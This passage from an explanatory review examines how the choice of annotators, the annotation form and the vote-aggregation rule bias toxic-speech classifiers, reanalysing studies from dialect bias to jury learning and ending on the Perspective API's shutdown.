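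Accuracy alone did not reveal the problem, because the Davidson classifier was right on 94.3% of the dialect posts and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Its accuracy and false positive rate on the dialect posts can both be that high only if the workers had labelled nearly nine in ten of those posts offensive. A classifier that flags almost all of them then usually matches the labels.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on two other collections. On 56 million posts sorted by dialect, the Davidson classifier gave an average probability of "offensive" of 38.7% to posts in African American English and 18.5% to white-aligned ones. On 5.4 million posts by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The survey result is useful because the dialect program is a crude guide to race, and its scores in that collection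 had a correlation of only 0.21 with being Black. Treating either gap as bias assumes that the average post is equally toxic in both dialects. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it.

To test whether the annotation form was partly responsible, Sap and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 1,351 posts, with different workers for each version of the task. When workers saw only the text, they judged that a post in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when the form gave the post's probable dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's probable race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 46.3% would have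 fallen with better instructions.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all the classifiers tended to label posts in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than posts in standard American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, still cites both this study and that of Sap and colleagues as evidence. The studies are not fully independent, though. For instance, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimates dialect with the same program that Sap and colleagues used, so it shares that program's mistakes.

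The cause is less certain. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a classifier could link the dialect with abuse even if every label were perfect, because models tend to exaggerate associations in their training data. This could have happened with the Davidson dataset, whose builders found posts by searching for terms associated with hate speech. Some slurs have friendly uses among Black speakers, so the search would have collected many dialect posts that contain them. *Harm Is Behavioural* describes a similar effect with identity words, which classifiers wrongly treat as signs of toxicity when they appear too often in the abusive training examples.

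*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that priming annotators with information about the author can reinforce their prejudices instead of suppressing them. It is also unclear whether hiring more Black annotators would have helped, since the later survey by Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white raters' judgements of dialect posts. The dialect studies establish that classifiers inherit the bias in their data, but not how much of it comes from the choice of annotators, the form they filled in or the way dataset builders combined their votes. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one and hold the others constant.

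### Changing only the aggregation rule

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, kept the posts and votes fixed and changed only how the votes were combined. They used two datasets about sexism. One has five judgements on each of about 5,700 Twitter posts. The other has three judgements on each of 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, and sorts the sexist ones into 11 kinds. They compared majority vote with minority aggregation, which keeps the label that the fewest annotators chose. Both rules give the same label when all annotators agree, so the comparison shows what majority vote discards.

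Five of the 11 kinds of sexism (threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating a particular woman) are harder to spot, and Pandya and colleagues consider them more harmful than casual insults. These five made up 26.13% of posts under minority aggregation, 10.88% under majority vote and 12.02% when an expert decided. Annotators had to choose one label per post, and most picked the obvious one. For a post that insulted an activist and demanded a long prison sentence to "punish her personally", the majority label was insults and profanity and the minority label was support for mistreatment.

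Random errors could produce part of the same gap, because careless clicks spread evenly across 11 classes would inflate the rare classes most. To check for this, an expert read 100 disputed posts from each dataset and found a defensible reason for the disagreement in 76% of the Gab and Reddit posts and 69% of the Twitter posts, which leaves a good deal of noise. The gap is also much smaller in the class shares the paper reports for its test data. Condescending advice accounts for 3.3% of those posts under majority vote and 4.1% under minority aggregation, compared with 0.9% and 4.6% in the breakdown behind the headline figures. The paper does not explain the difference.

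Pandya and colleagues say they make no claims about minority annotators. They studied minority labels, which an annotator from any group can give, so their results don't show that majority vote removes the opinions of women or any other group.

They then trained two language models, BERT and its variant RoBERTa, on each set of labels. With majority labels, condescending advice fell from 3.3% of the test posts to 0.15% of each model's predictions, and support for mistreatment fell from 2.8% to 0.8% for BERT and 0.7% for RoBERTa. With minority labels, support for mistreatment fell only from 3.9% to about 2.4%. This resembles a threshold effect, in which a label that seldom wins the vote is almost never predicted. However, the models were bad at telling the 11 classes apart, with F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect, so they may have dropped the rarest classes only because they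 had too few examples of them.

On the Twitter posts, where the label was just sexist or not, small differences in the labels became large ones in the predictions:

| Share of posts called sexist | Majority labels | Minority labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | 31.46% | 34.32% | 2.86 |
| Predicted by BERT | 31.46% | 43.37% | 9.91 |
| Predicted by RoBERTa | 28.29% | 48.57% | 20.28 |

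The table's BERT row contains an error, since its two printed shares differ by 11.91. Pandya and colleagues conclude from the growth in the gap, from about 3 points to between 10 and 20, that models amplify the bias of an aggregation rule. The table supports the narrower conclusion that most of the gap comes from minority voting, a rule nobody normally uses. RoBERTa stayed within about 3 points of its labels when it learned from majority votes but overshot them by 14 when it learned from minority votes.

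The disputed posts are probably the reason. Annotators agreed unanimously on 66% of the Twitter posts, and minority aggregation reverses the label on all the others. The share of posts labelled sexist rose by only 2.86 points, so the rule must have turned roughly 18% of all posts from harmless to sexist and 16% from sexist to harmless. It labels a post sexist when one or two of five annotators find it sexist, but harmless when three or four do. No classifier can sensibly learn that rule from the words, and F1 scores dropped from about 0.83 to 0.68. The large gap shows how unstable predictions become when labels contradict each other, but it is weak evidence that majority voting itself exaggerates the majority's view.

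### What aggregated labels cost against a reference

*Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) uses two datasets with reference labels, which are needed to tell whether a label is wrong. In the first, workers guessed whether 1,000 Florida defendants would reoffend, with 20 workers on each case, and the reference is the record of who did. In the second, workers judged 14,000 online comments for toxicity, and the reference can only be other human judgement.

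They combined the votes in three ways: majority vote, Dawid and Skene's weighting method, and Learning from Crowds, which estimates separately how often each worker catches positive cases and clears negative ones. Then they trained two common kinds of classifier on each set of labels, and again on the reference labels, and tested all of them against the reference. Every classifier that learned from aggregated labels was less accurate:

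| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 2.55 to 2.86 |
| Reoffending | Random forest | 6.04 to 7.63 |
| Toxicity | Logistic regression | 3.96 to 4.32 |
| Toxicity | Random forest | 4.63 to 6.23 |

The random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, lost more in both datasets, probably because it also fitted more of the workers' mistakes. The choice of aggregation method mattered less. Learning from Crowds produced slightly more accurate labels than majority vote (66.4% against 65.8% for the defendants), but the gap between groups was also slightly larger.

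Lazier and colleagues also report that the classifiers became less fair. The differences are between 0.04 and 0.07 for the demographic parity gap and between 0.01 and 0.09 for a measure that compares error rates, but their direction is unclear. The paper describes each difference as the reference model's value minus the other model's, and all the printed values are positive. Taken literally, this means the reference model has the larger gap and is less fair, which contradicts the text. The text is probably right and the formula reversed, but this can't be confirmed from the numbers alone.

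A worker counts as "unfair" here if their answers differ between groups of the people or comments judged. Singer and colleagues, who reused both sources, separate Black defendants from all others, and comments that mention a discriminated group from those that don't. The worker's own race or sex plays no part, so the study can't show whether any group of workers was outvoted.

Lazier and colleagues tried to reduce bias by removing unfair workers, but the labels became less accurate. Many of the unfair workers were accurate. In the toxicity data, workers who were right 80% to 90% of the time had an average demographic parity gap of 0.45, compared with 0.24 for those who were right 30% to 40% of the time. If the reference labels differ between groups, a worker who matches them perfectly must show the same difference, so excluding workers with large gaps will exclude accurate ones. Removing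 workers also left some defendants and comments with no workers, so they dropped out of the data.

A cut-off at a gap of 0.2 would also exclude many unbiased workers by chance. Each worker in the reoffending study saw 50 defendants. If 25 of them were Black and a worker decided each prediction by tossing a coin, the worker would still show a gap of 0.2 or more about one time in five.

Correcting for bias while training the classifier did not solve the problem either. Lazier and colleagues tried two standard methods that limit group gaps during training. These methods control how many people in each group the classifier flags, but it still learns whom to flag from wrong labels. It can satisfy such a limit by wrongly flagging more people in the other group. FairTD, which estimates each worker's bias towards each group and corrects it while combining the votes, often matched or beat the better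 of the two methods. Lazier and colleagues recommend using it alone or together with fair training. Singer and colleagues later found that their correction, applied to ordinary majority votes, did at least as well as FairTD. Developers may therefore not need a special way of combining votes if they correct the labels before training.

### Changing only who labels

In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues used Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten workers. They built ten training sets from men's ratings, ten from women's and ten from a mixture, and tested the resulting classifiers on comments rated by men, by women or by both.

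| Classifier learned from | Toxic comments caught, by men's ratings | Toxic comments caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 46% | 42% |
| Women | 47% | 43% |

The sex of the people who supplied the training labels made a difference of one point, while the sex of those who supplied the test labels made a difference of four. Classifiers trained on either sex's labels matched women's judgement less well. In Binns and colleagues' figures, the classifiers missed more of what women found toxic and cleared harmless comments at similar rates on both test sets. This contradicts their description of the gap as more false positives on women's ratings, meaning speech that women accepted and the classifier flagged.

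The paper also reports that women found comments slightly less toxic than men did, whereas *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* reports that women flagged more of the Wikipedia comments as toxic. The conflict may come from the dataset's scale, which gives very toxic comments the lowest score. Women's lower average would then mean that they were the stricter group, which would fit with the classifiers missing more of the comments women found toxic.

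Sampling may also account for some of the gap. Only 28.6% of the workers were women, so a typical comment had about three female raters. Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings per comment with replacement, so the women's samples often repeated the same three opinions. Averages of fewer people's ratings are noisier and harder for any classifier to predict. Wilms, Stoll and Ziegele (2026), in *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education*, describe a later study of the Wikipedia data that found no significant effect of gender on classifying personal attacks, but did find effects of first language, age and education.

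Wilms and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They recruited 681 German crowd workers with low, medium or high formal education, and three workers from each level judged each of 13,677 comments. They took a majority vote within each level and trained a separate copy of a German BERT model on each of the three resulting sets of labels. When predicting whether a comment was valuable to the discussion, each model scored above 0.9 on labels from its own education group and significantly lower on labels from the others.

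These scores are too high to be strong evidence that classifiers absorb a group's standards. Two workers with low education chose the same answer for a comment only 64% of the time. If the group splits 77 to 23 on every comment, two workers agree at that rate, and the majority vote of three workers matches the group's majority 86% of the time. No other distribution of disagreement gives a higher figure. Even a program that knew how the group leaned on each comment could therefore match its majority votes only about 86% of the time. The limit for the other two groups is about 91%.

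Wilms and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to overfitting, meaning that a model memorises its training examples. But memorising raises a test score only if the test comments are among those examples, and the researchers report keeping the training and test comments separate. If some test comments had leaked into training anyway, each model would do very well on its own group's labels and badly on the others', which is the pattern they found. The incivility models performed worse still. Those trained on highly educated workers' labels averaged an F1 score of 0.0, apparently because only about one comment in eight was uncivil and the models stopped flagging anything.

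Their comparison of the labels themselves doesn't depend on the models. On 1,540 comments that research assistants had coded in detail, contempt multiplied the odds of an "uncivil" label by 6.1 among highly educated workers and 3.0 among those with little education. Vulgar language raised the odds for the highly educated and had no significant effect for the least educated. The analysis counts each comment nine times, for a total of 13,860 cases, so these estimates are less certain than they look.

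Real groups differ in many ways at once, so Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated two kinds of annotator. They used 3,000 tweets and the share of 12 real annotators who had called each one offensive. Type A annotators called a tweet offensive at a rate a fixed amount below that share, and type B at a rate the same amount above it. A balanced pool had six of each type, and the most skewed pool had nine of type A and three of type B.

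Eckman and colleagues trained on individual votes rather than aggregated labels, so any effect comes from recruitment alone. If the two types each depart from the real share by 30 points, the skewed pool's average is 15 points too low, so a tweet that 60% of a balanced population finds offensive appears to be one that only 45% find offensive. In the experiment, models trained on skewed pools gave scores further from the real shares, and the error grew with the difference between the two types.

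The F1 score barely changed. Eckman and colleagues explain that F1 counts only yes-or-no predictions, which respond less to shifts in the classifier's scores. It may also have barely changed because they split each simulated dataset into training and test tweets, so the test answers probably had the same skew as the training answers. A developer who tests a classifier on labels from the same pool as its training labels would miss the bias in the same way.

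Their remedy, PAIR, copies the votes of the scarce type of annotator until the pool matches the population. Counting each of three type B votes per tweet twice brought the scores for offensive language almost back to those of a balanced pool. PAIR did not help for hate speech, partly because of how the simulation worked. Most tweets had almost no hate speech votes, so type A's count had little room to fall while type B's still rose, and even the balanced pool overstated how much hate speech people saw. But PAIR did appear to help on the tweets that divided people most evenly. It closely resembles reweighting votes by the annotators' group and has the same limits.

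### Changing only the task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 American workers relabel 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five forms, which had the same definitions and examples and differed only in layout. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, workers labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When workers went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language, they labelled 33.5% as hate speech, a quarter more. For comparison, women flagged about a third more of the Wikipedia comments as toxic than men did. A difference between two datasets can therefore look like a difference between groups of annotators when it is caused by the layout of the form.

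Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of BERT models for each layout, again on the individual votes. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.48 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models' predictions agreed more closely, scoring between 0.75 and 0.84, so training had evidently averaged out much of the random variation in the small panels. Some differences persisted, and the models trained on votes from the single-screen layout were the worst at recognising offensive language. But models did not do better on test labels from their own layout, so it is doubtful that each had learned a distinct standard.

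The wording of the question seems to matter more. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some workers whether an item had certain features, such as whether a comment was obscene, and counted the item as a violation if it had any forbidden feature. They told other workers the rule and asked whether the item broke it. The study covered 2,000 items in each of four settings, with 20 workers per item for each question. The two methods should logically agree, but workers found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The difference was under 8 percentage points for online comments and for clothing, and between 15 and 20 for school meals and for dogs in apartment buildings.

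Classifiers trained on the feature answers flagged too many violations. Measured against people's direct judgements of the rule, they lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been noise. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could hurt someone. In this test, the effect of the wording was almost the same for comments that mentioned men and comments that mentioned women. The two kinds of classifier differed in how many violations they found by 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women.

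The company's form asked whether the comment "There goes the neighbourhood" was hateful. On this evidence, asking whether it broke the site's rules would probably have produced fewer objections. That would spare harmless authors but give the Roma family less protection.

None of these experiments varied the annotators, the task and the aggregation rule on the same texts, so their effects cannot be ranked by size. Kern and colleagues' data come close to allowing this. They published all 15 votes on each tweet along with the annotators' backgrounds, so anyone could combine the votes by different rules and retrain the classifiers. But each layout has only three votes per tweet, so in any given layout most tweets would have no vote from a small group.

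## Training on separate judgements instead of one label

A system that gives one answer has to combine annotators' judgements at some point, but it can do so after training instead of before. In preliminary work on toxic sentences, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues found that models trained on annotators' separate labels predicted minority opinions more accurately than models trained on aggregated ones (*Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, 2018). Later designs predict the split among annotators, each annotator's own answer, or the answers of a group the developer chooses.

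The simplest designs train on soft labels, which record how many annotators chose each label but not who they were.

### One output for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model that predicts each annotator's answer. They used the hate speech dataset from Prabhakaran and colleagues' re-analysis, in which 18 people labelled posts from the social network Gab. A shared copy of BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's answer from the list. Training on a post adjusts BERT and the output layers of the people who labelled it. The model labels a new post by majority vote over the 18 predictions.

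One argument for training on separate judgements is that majority labels can contradict one another. If different panels judge two posts containing the same phrase, one may be labelled hateful and the other harmless. Each annotator's labels should be more consistent, and so easier for a model to learn.

The 18-output model had an F1 score of 0.595 against the majority labels, compared with 0.573 for an ordinary model trained on those labels. The gain came from fewer false alarms. About 59% of the 18-output model's flags were right, compared with 50% of the ordinary model's, but it caught only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69%. People who need protection from abuse might prefer the ordinary model.

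The design needs many labels from each person. In the emotion dataset from the same re-analysis, 29 of the 82 annotators supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each. Some had never marked a given emotion as present, so their output layers had no positive examples to learn from. The multi-output model beat the ordinary one on only two of the six emotions. When Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 annotators, it did better on four, each by less than one point. But dropping annotators conflicts with the method's aim of preserving everyone's judgement.

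A clearer benefit is that the spread of the outputs shows which posts divide people. On the Gab data, this spread tracked the annotators' disagreement better than two standard measures of model uncertainty. It was also much wider when the final answer was wrong, with an average variance of 0.170 against 0.049 when it was right (the maximum is 0.25). A company could send posts with a wide spread to human moderators. However, a model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so a company that only needs to flag these posts doesn't have to model each annotator.

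The final vote can still discard what some outputs have learned. One Gab post said it was fine to be a Nazi, and every annotator who saw it labelled it hateful. Only 8 of the model's 18 outputs did the same, so the model classified the post as not hateful.

### Annotators who label very little

Crowdsourced datasets often have thousands of annotators with about twenty labels each, which is too few to train a separate output layer. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, instead give each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. They add it to the list that represents the text and pass the sum to one output layer that all annotators share:

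score = output layer(text + annotator).

Training pulls together the embeddings of annotators who gave a text the same label and pushes apart those of annotators who disagreed. A penalty keeps the embeddings small, so the embedding of an annotator who labelled few texts stays close to the typical annotator's.

The models' F1 scores were calculated separately for each annotator and then averaged, so a person with twenty labels counted as much as one with a thousand. On offensive tweets labelled by 819 people, the embedding model scored 0.697, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.619 for a model with one output per annotator. The majority-label model, which ignored differences between annotators, thus did better than the model that gave each annotator an undertrained output.

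The embedding model also narrowed a gap in accuracy. The majority-trained model was 14 points less accurate for the quarter of annotators who least often agreed with the majority than for the rest, and the embedding model cut this gap to 7 points. On a dataset about irony, the gap only fell from 14 points to 12.

If the output layer is a single linear step, as Mokhberian and colleagues describe it, adding the two lists means that an annotator's embedding shifts the score by the same amount for every text. The model can learn that someone is strict, but it ranks texts in the same order for everyone, so it could not represent two groups that each find a different comment offensive.

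The model also can't distinguish dissenters from careless workers. In a test with eight artificial annotators who always voted against the majority, it gave them a distinct region. The researchers warn that a coordinated group of bad actors could gain influence this way.

Another way to cope with sparse labels is to merge people who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this without any demographic information:

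1. For each pair of annotators, measure how often they agree on the items that both labelled, corrected for chance.
2. Sort the annotators into a few clusters, usually three, so that people who agree are together.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster and train the model to predict each cluster's label.
4. Combine the predictions by a majority vote among the clusters.

The tests covered 40 datasets in 18 languages, mostly African. Clustering applied to only 15 datasets, because in the others the same few people had labelled every item. In 13 of the 15, the best version with clusters beat the best version with individual annotators, sometimes by less than a point.

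The larger gains over majority-vote training are less convincing. A program that called every Nigerian Pidgin tweet negative would get an F1 score of about 0.24, and one that called every Mozambican Portuguese tweet neutral would get about 0.265. The majority-vote models scored 0.235 and 0.265, so they had probably learned to give the same answer every time, and almost any working model would have beaten them.

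Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the panels' majority labels. Their results can therefore show that clustering predicts the majority better, but not that it preserves other views, which can still be lost when two clusters outvote a third.

### Choosing whose ratings count

In the designs so far, everyone's predicted answer counts equally or nearly so. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person running the classifier decide who counts. They trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' survey, whose toxicity ratings run from 0 to 4. The model takes in the comment, the annotator's groups (such as race, gender and politics) and an embedding for that individual. The group information gives it a starting guess about people with few ratings, and the individual embedding corrects the guess. A prediction then works as follows:

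1. The user describes who should fill each seat of a jury, for example six women and six men.
2. The program draws matching annotators at random.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating, and the program averages them.
4. The program repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's result and how much the juries varied.

This resembles the reweighting by group that Ueda and colleagues tested, but it uses predicted ratings, so it works even if nobody from a group saw the comment. If the predictions are accurate, the comment that 80% of a small group and 30% of everyone else find harmful gets an average of 0.47 from a jury of twelve with four seats for the group, and 0.51 from one with five. With a threshold of 0.5, the first jury would keep the comment up and the second would remove it.

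The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary model, which predicts the same rating for everyone. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as large in these juries as in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. The juries changed 14% of the classifications. Whether the new classifications were better depends on whether the moderators chose the right people.

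A moderator may not know whom a comment insults, or may choose jurors who share the moderator's opinions. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) therefore uses a model to find the target group. One part of the system takes a comment and identifies the groups it may harm. The other part takes a short description of an annotator, followed by the comment, and predicts that person's rating. The description covers demographics and answers to survey questions, such as whether the person has been a target of toxic comments. The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to the target group.

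On the same survey data, the average error on individual ratings fell from 0.88 with the text alone to 0.69 with the full description. When members of the target group judged comments about their own group, it fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The system's weak point is identifying which groups a comment targets. In 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, it named exactly the right groups in 58% and was at least partly right in 81%. Accuracy also varied by annotator group, with an average error above 1.24 points for transgender annotators, who are often targets of abuse.

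The system would probably fail on "There goes the neighbourhood" because the sentence names no group. Even if the system guessed that it was about Roma people, it could not select Roma annotators, because the survey has no Roma category.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, published in November, need only the annotator's group, with no individual profile. A separate output for every pairing of annotator group and target group would spread the data too thinly, since some pairings make up about 1% of it. They learn one embedding and one output layer for each annotator group and for each target group, then add the parts:

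z = text + annotator group + target group

score = annotator group's output(z) + target group's output(z).

Each annotator group has its own output layer, so the model can learn that two groups rank the same comments differently, which it could not do with a simple added embedding. With four groups on each side, using one layer per group instead of one per pair of groups takes eight output layers rather than sixteen. With fifty on each side, it takes 100 rather than 2,500.

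The user then sets a weight π(a, t) for how much annotator group a counts when a comment is about group t. The weights for each target group add up to 1, and the final probability is the weighted average of the predictions for the annotator groups. The user can change the weights without retraining the model. In the experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to annotators from the target group.

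They tested four racial groups on a dataset of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The model had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that describes the annotator's group in words, as Fleisig and colleagues do, and 0.49 for one that considers only the target. It caught 70% of toxic posts for the Black group but 53% for the Asian group. This 17-point gap was smaller than the other models' gaps of 23 and 29 points. When the system had to detect the target group itself, its F1 score fell to 0.59 and the gap grew to 20 points.

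Reducing each group's votes to one label before training lowered the F1 score only from 0.65 to 0.64. At least on these data, most of the benefit came from keeping the groups separate rather than the individuals within them.

### An experiment in which nothing helped

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* concludes that changes to training cannot recover what a vote has discarded, and that the remedy must come during labelling. The study used HateXplain, which has three judgements per post, to train the same kind of language model in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

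| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the panel was unanimous | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when the panel split | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Split panels where the model chose an outvoted label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

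"Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority label, which explains much of the gap. Suppose 80% of a large pool would call every post in a set offensive, and the other 20% would call it hateful. A classifier does best by always answering "offensive". It would match the majority label of 98% of the unanimous panels but only 80% of the split ones, a gap of 18 points even though the posts are all alike. If the pool divided 60 to 40, no classifier could match more than 60% of the split panels. Some of the 22 points would therefore remain even if a model learned people's opinions perfectly.

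The paper also reports that the models sided with the majority on about 70% of disputed posts, but its accuracy figures imply 55% to 58%. The 70% seems to include posts on which the model gave a label that nobody on the panel had chosen. On the remaining posts, the models chose the majority's label about twice as often as the outvoted one. A randomly chosen member of a panel that split two to one would do the same, so the figures don't show that the models favoured the majority more than the annotators did.

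The test of separate outputs is even weaker, because the study averaged all 106 outputs for each post and compared the result with the majority label. This aggregates the judgements again, as the paper acknowledges, and gives a model no credit for predicting dissenting judgements correctly. Jury learning would avoid weighting every output equally, but HateXplain has no demographic data for choosing a jury.

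Without such data, the study also can't show that the disagreement reflects values. It found that annotators who chose different labels had highlighted mostly the same words as their reasons, and took this as evidence that they had understood the post the same way but set different thresholds. But a tired annotator who highlights a slur and then clicks the wrong label would produce the same pattern. With three judgements per post, one person's mistake is enough to create a disagreement.

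The finding about confidence is better supported. The majority-trained model's wrong answers on disputed posts had an average confidence of 0.71, so a site that removes posts scored above 0.7 would remove many of them without a human check. Soft labels reduced that confidence without lowering overall accuracy. The lower figure for separate outputs is harder to interpret, because averaging outputs that disagree automatically lowers confidence.

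### Whether it helps to know the annotators' groups

An average difference between groups may not help much in predicting one member's answers. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information improves models of annotators. They built a model with one output for each of 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' survey, then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all annotators aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

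Layers for real groups worked no better than layers for random ones. For women's ratings, the F1 score was 0.622 without group layers, 0.623 with them and 0.624 with random groups. Age, education and sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They gave the model all of an annotator's recorded traits at once and trained it to give similar representations to annotators who label alike. Its F1 score on individual ratings was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with one output per annotator and 0.486 for a model trained on majority labels. They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit because about twenty labels per person are too few to train a separate output layer for each, and because using one trait at a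 time is too crude.

Both arguments are plausible, but the studies also asked different questions. Orlikowski and colleagues added group information to a model that already had some information about each individual. The others mostly started from a model that knew nothing about the annotator:

| Study | Starting point | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues | One output per annotator | One group trait | No significant gain |
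| Zhang and Çöltekin | Model trained on majority labels | All traits together | F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.645 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Text alone | Demographic description | Error fell from 0.88 to 0.79 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Text and group traits | Individual identity | Error fell from 0.81 to 0.61 |

Together, the results suggest that group information gives a useful first guess about a new rater but adds little once a model has enough of that person's own ratings. Whether twenty ratings are enough depends on the model.

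The gain also depends on how well the majority-trained model already performs. When Zhang and Çöltekin repeated their experiment with a different language model, RoBERTa, the majority-trained model reached 0.613 on toxicity, so the gain shrank from 16 points to 3. On their second dataset, which covers hate speech, the gain shrank to less than one point. Fleisig and colleagues also gained little from using single traits. Race alone left the error at 0.88, the same as with no information, and gender alone raised it to 1.0.

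A detailed profile may also identify an individual annotator. Over 91% of the profiles that Fleisig and colleagues used, which combined demographics and survey answers, were unique to one annotator. In Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech data, all but one of the 2,263 annotators in the test set also appeared in training. A model could therefore learn that the person with a certain combination of age, income, education and politics is strict, without learning anything about older or poorer people in general. Researchers could check this by giving each annotator another person's profile and keeping the swap in both training and testing. If the model did just as well, it would be using the profiles to recognise individuals rather than to learn about groups.

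### The costs of modelling people by group

Profiles that identify one person are a privacy risk, especially when they include sexual orientation or religion. Fleisig and colleagues looked for a shorter questionnaire and found that three items (race, the kinds of social media people use, and whether they think toxic comments are a problem) predicted ratings as accurately as the full demographic list, with an error of 0.79. Using all the questions lowered the error to 0.69. They add that members of persecuted groups may not be safe identifying themselves to a dataset builder at all. Asking only for broad groups, as Gupta and colleagues do, reveals less about each person, but they had to leave out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators because the data had too few of them.

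Recruiting more people from targeted groups means paying them to read abuse aimed at their own groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* recommends such recruitment, with fair pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, and mental-health support as minimum conditions. It also warns against deciding too easily who speaks for a community.

Predicted ratings could spare people some of this reading, but they depend on the few people who rated the original comments. In Orlikowski and colleagues' sample, 23 of the 5,002 annotators were non-binary. If each rated about 22 comments, roughly 500 ratings would represent non-binary people's judgement on every future comment. Such predictions are also hard to test. Zhang and Çöltekin had 64 ratings by non-binary annotators in one test set and 86 in the other, and they caution against trusting their good scores for small groups. Fleisig and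 colleagues suggest using predictions to decide when to ask a community, not as a substitute for asking.

Another danger is treating a group as if it had one opinion. Jury learning reduces this danger by drawing individual annotators and showing how the juries vary. Fleisig and colleagues predict the spread of ratings within the target group, so a company can see when its members disagree. A single weight for the whole group hides this disagreement unless the company also looks at the predicted probability. Some comments, such as a claim that members of one group attacked members of another, have no obvious target group whose view should prevail.

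Someone must set the weights, and the software doesn't restrict the choice. A site owner could fill all twelve jury seats with people who find complaints about racism toxic, and the classifier would remove those complaints more reliably than a majority vote does. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights could deliberately favour privileged groups, and they ask companies to disclose the weights they use. Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary site whose owner invites members to try out different juries and agree on one. That gives the decision some legitimacy, although people already driven off the site by abuse would have no say in it.

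## Audits of classifiers in use

Outsiders rarely see the votes behind a moderation system's training labels, but they can still audit the system. They can send it texts and record its scores to see whose harmless speech it flags and what abuse it misses.

### Perspective and its labels

The best-documented case is Perspective, which Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack (an attack on someone's social group). At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* used it. The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers customers no direct help in moving to another service.

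*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Researchers compared it with other classifiers in 83 of the papers. In another 140, they used it as a measuring tool to study online debate, clean the training text of language models or grade those models' answers.

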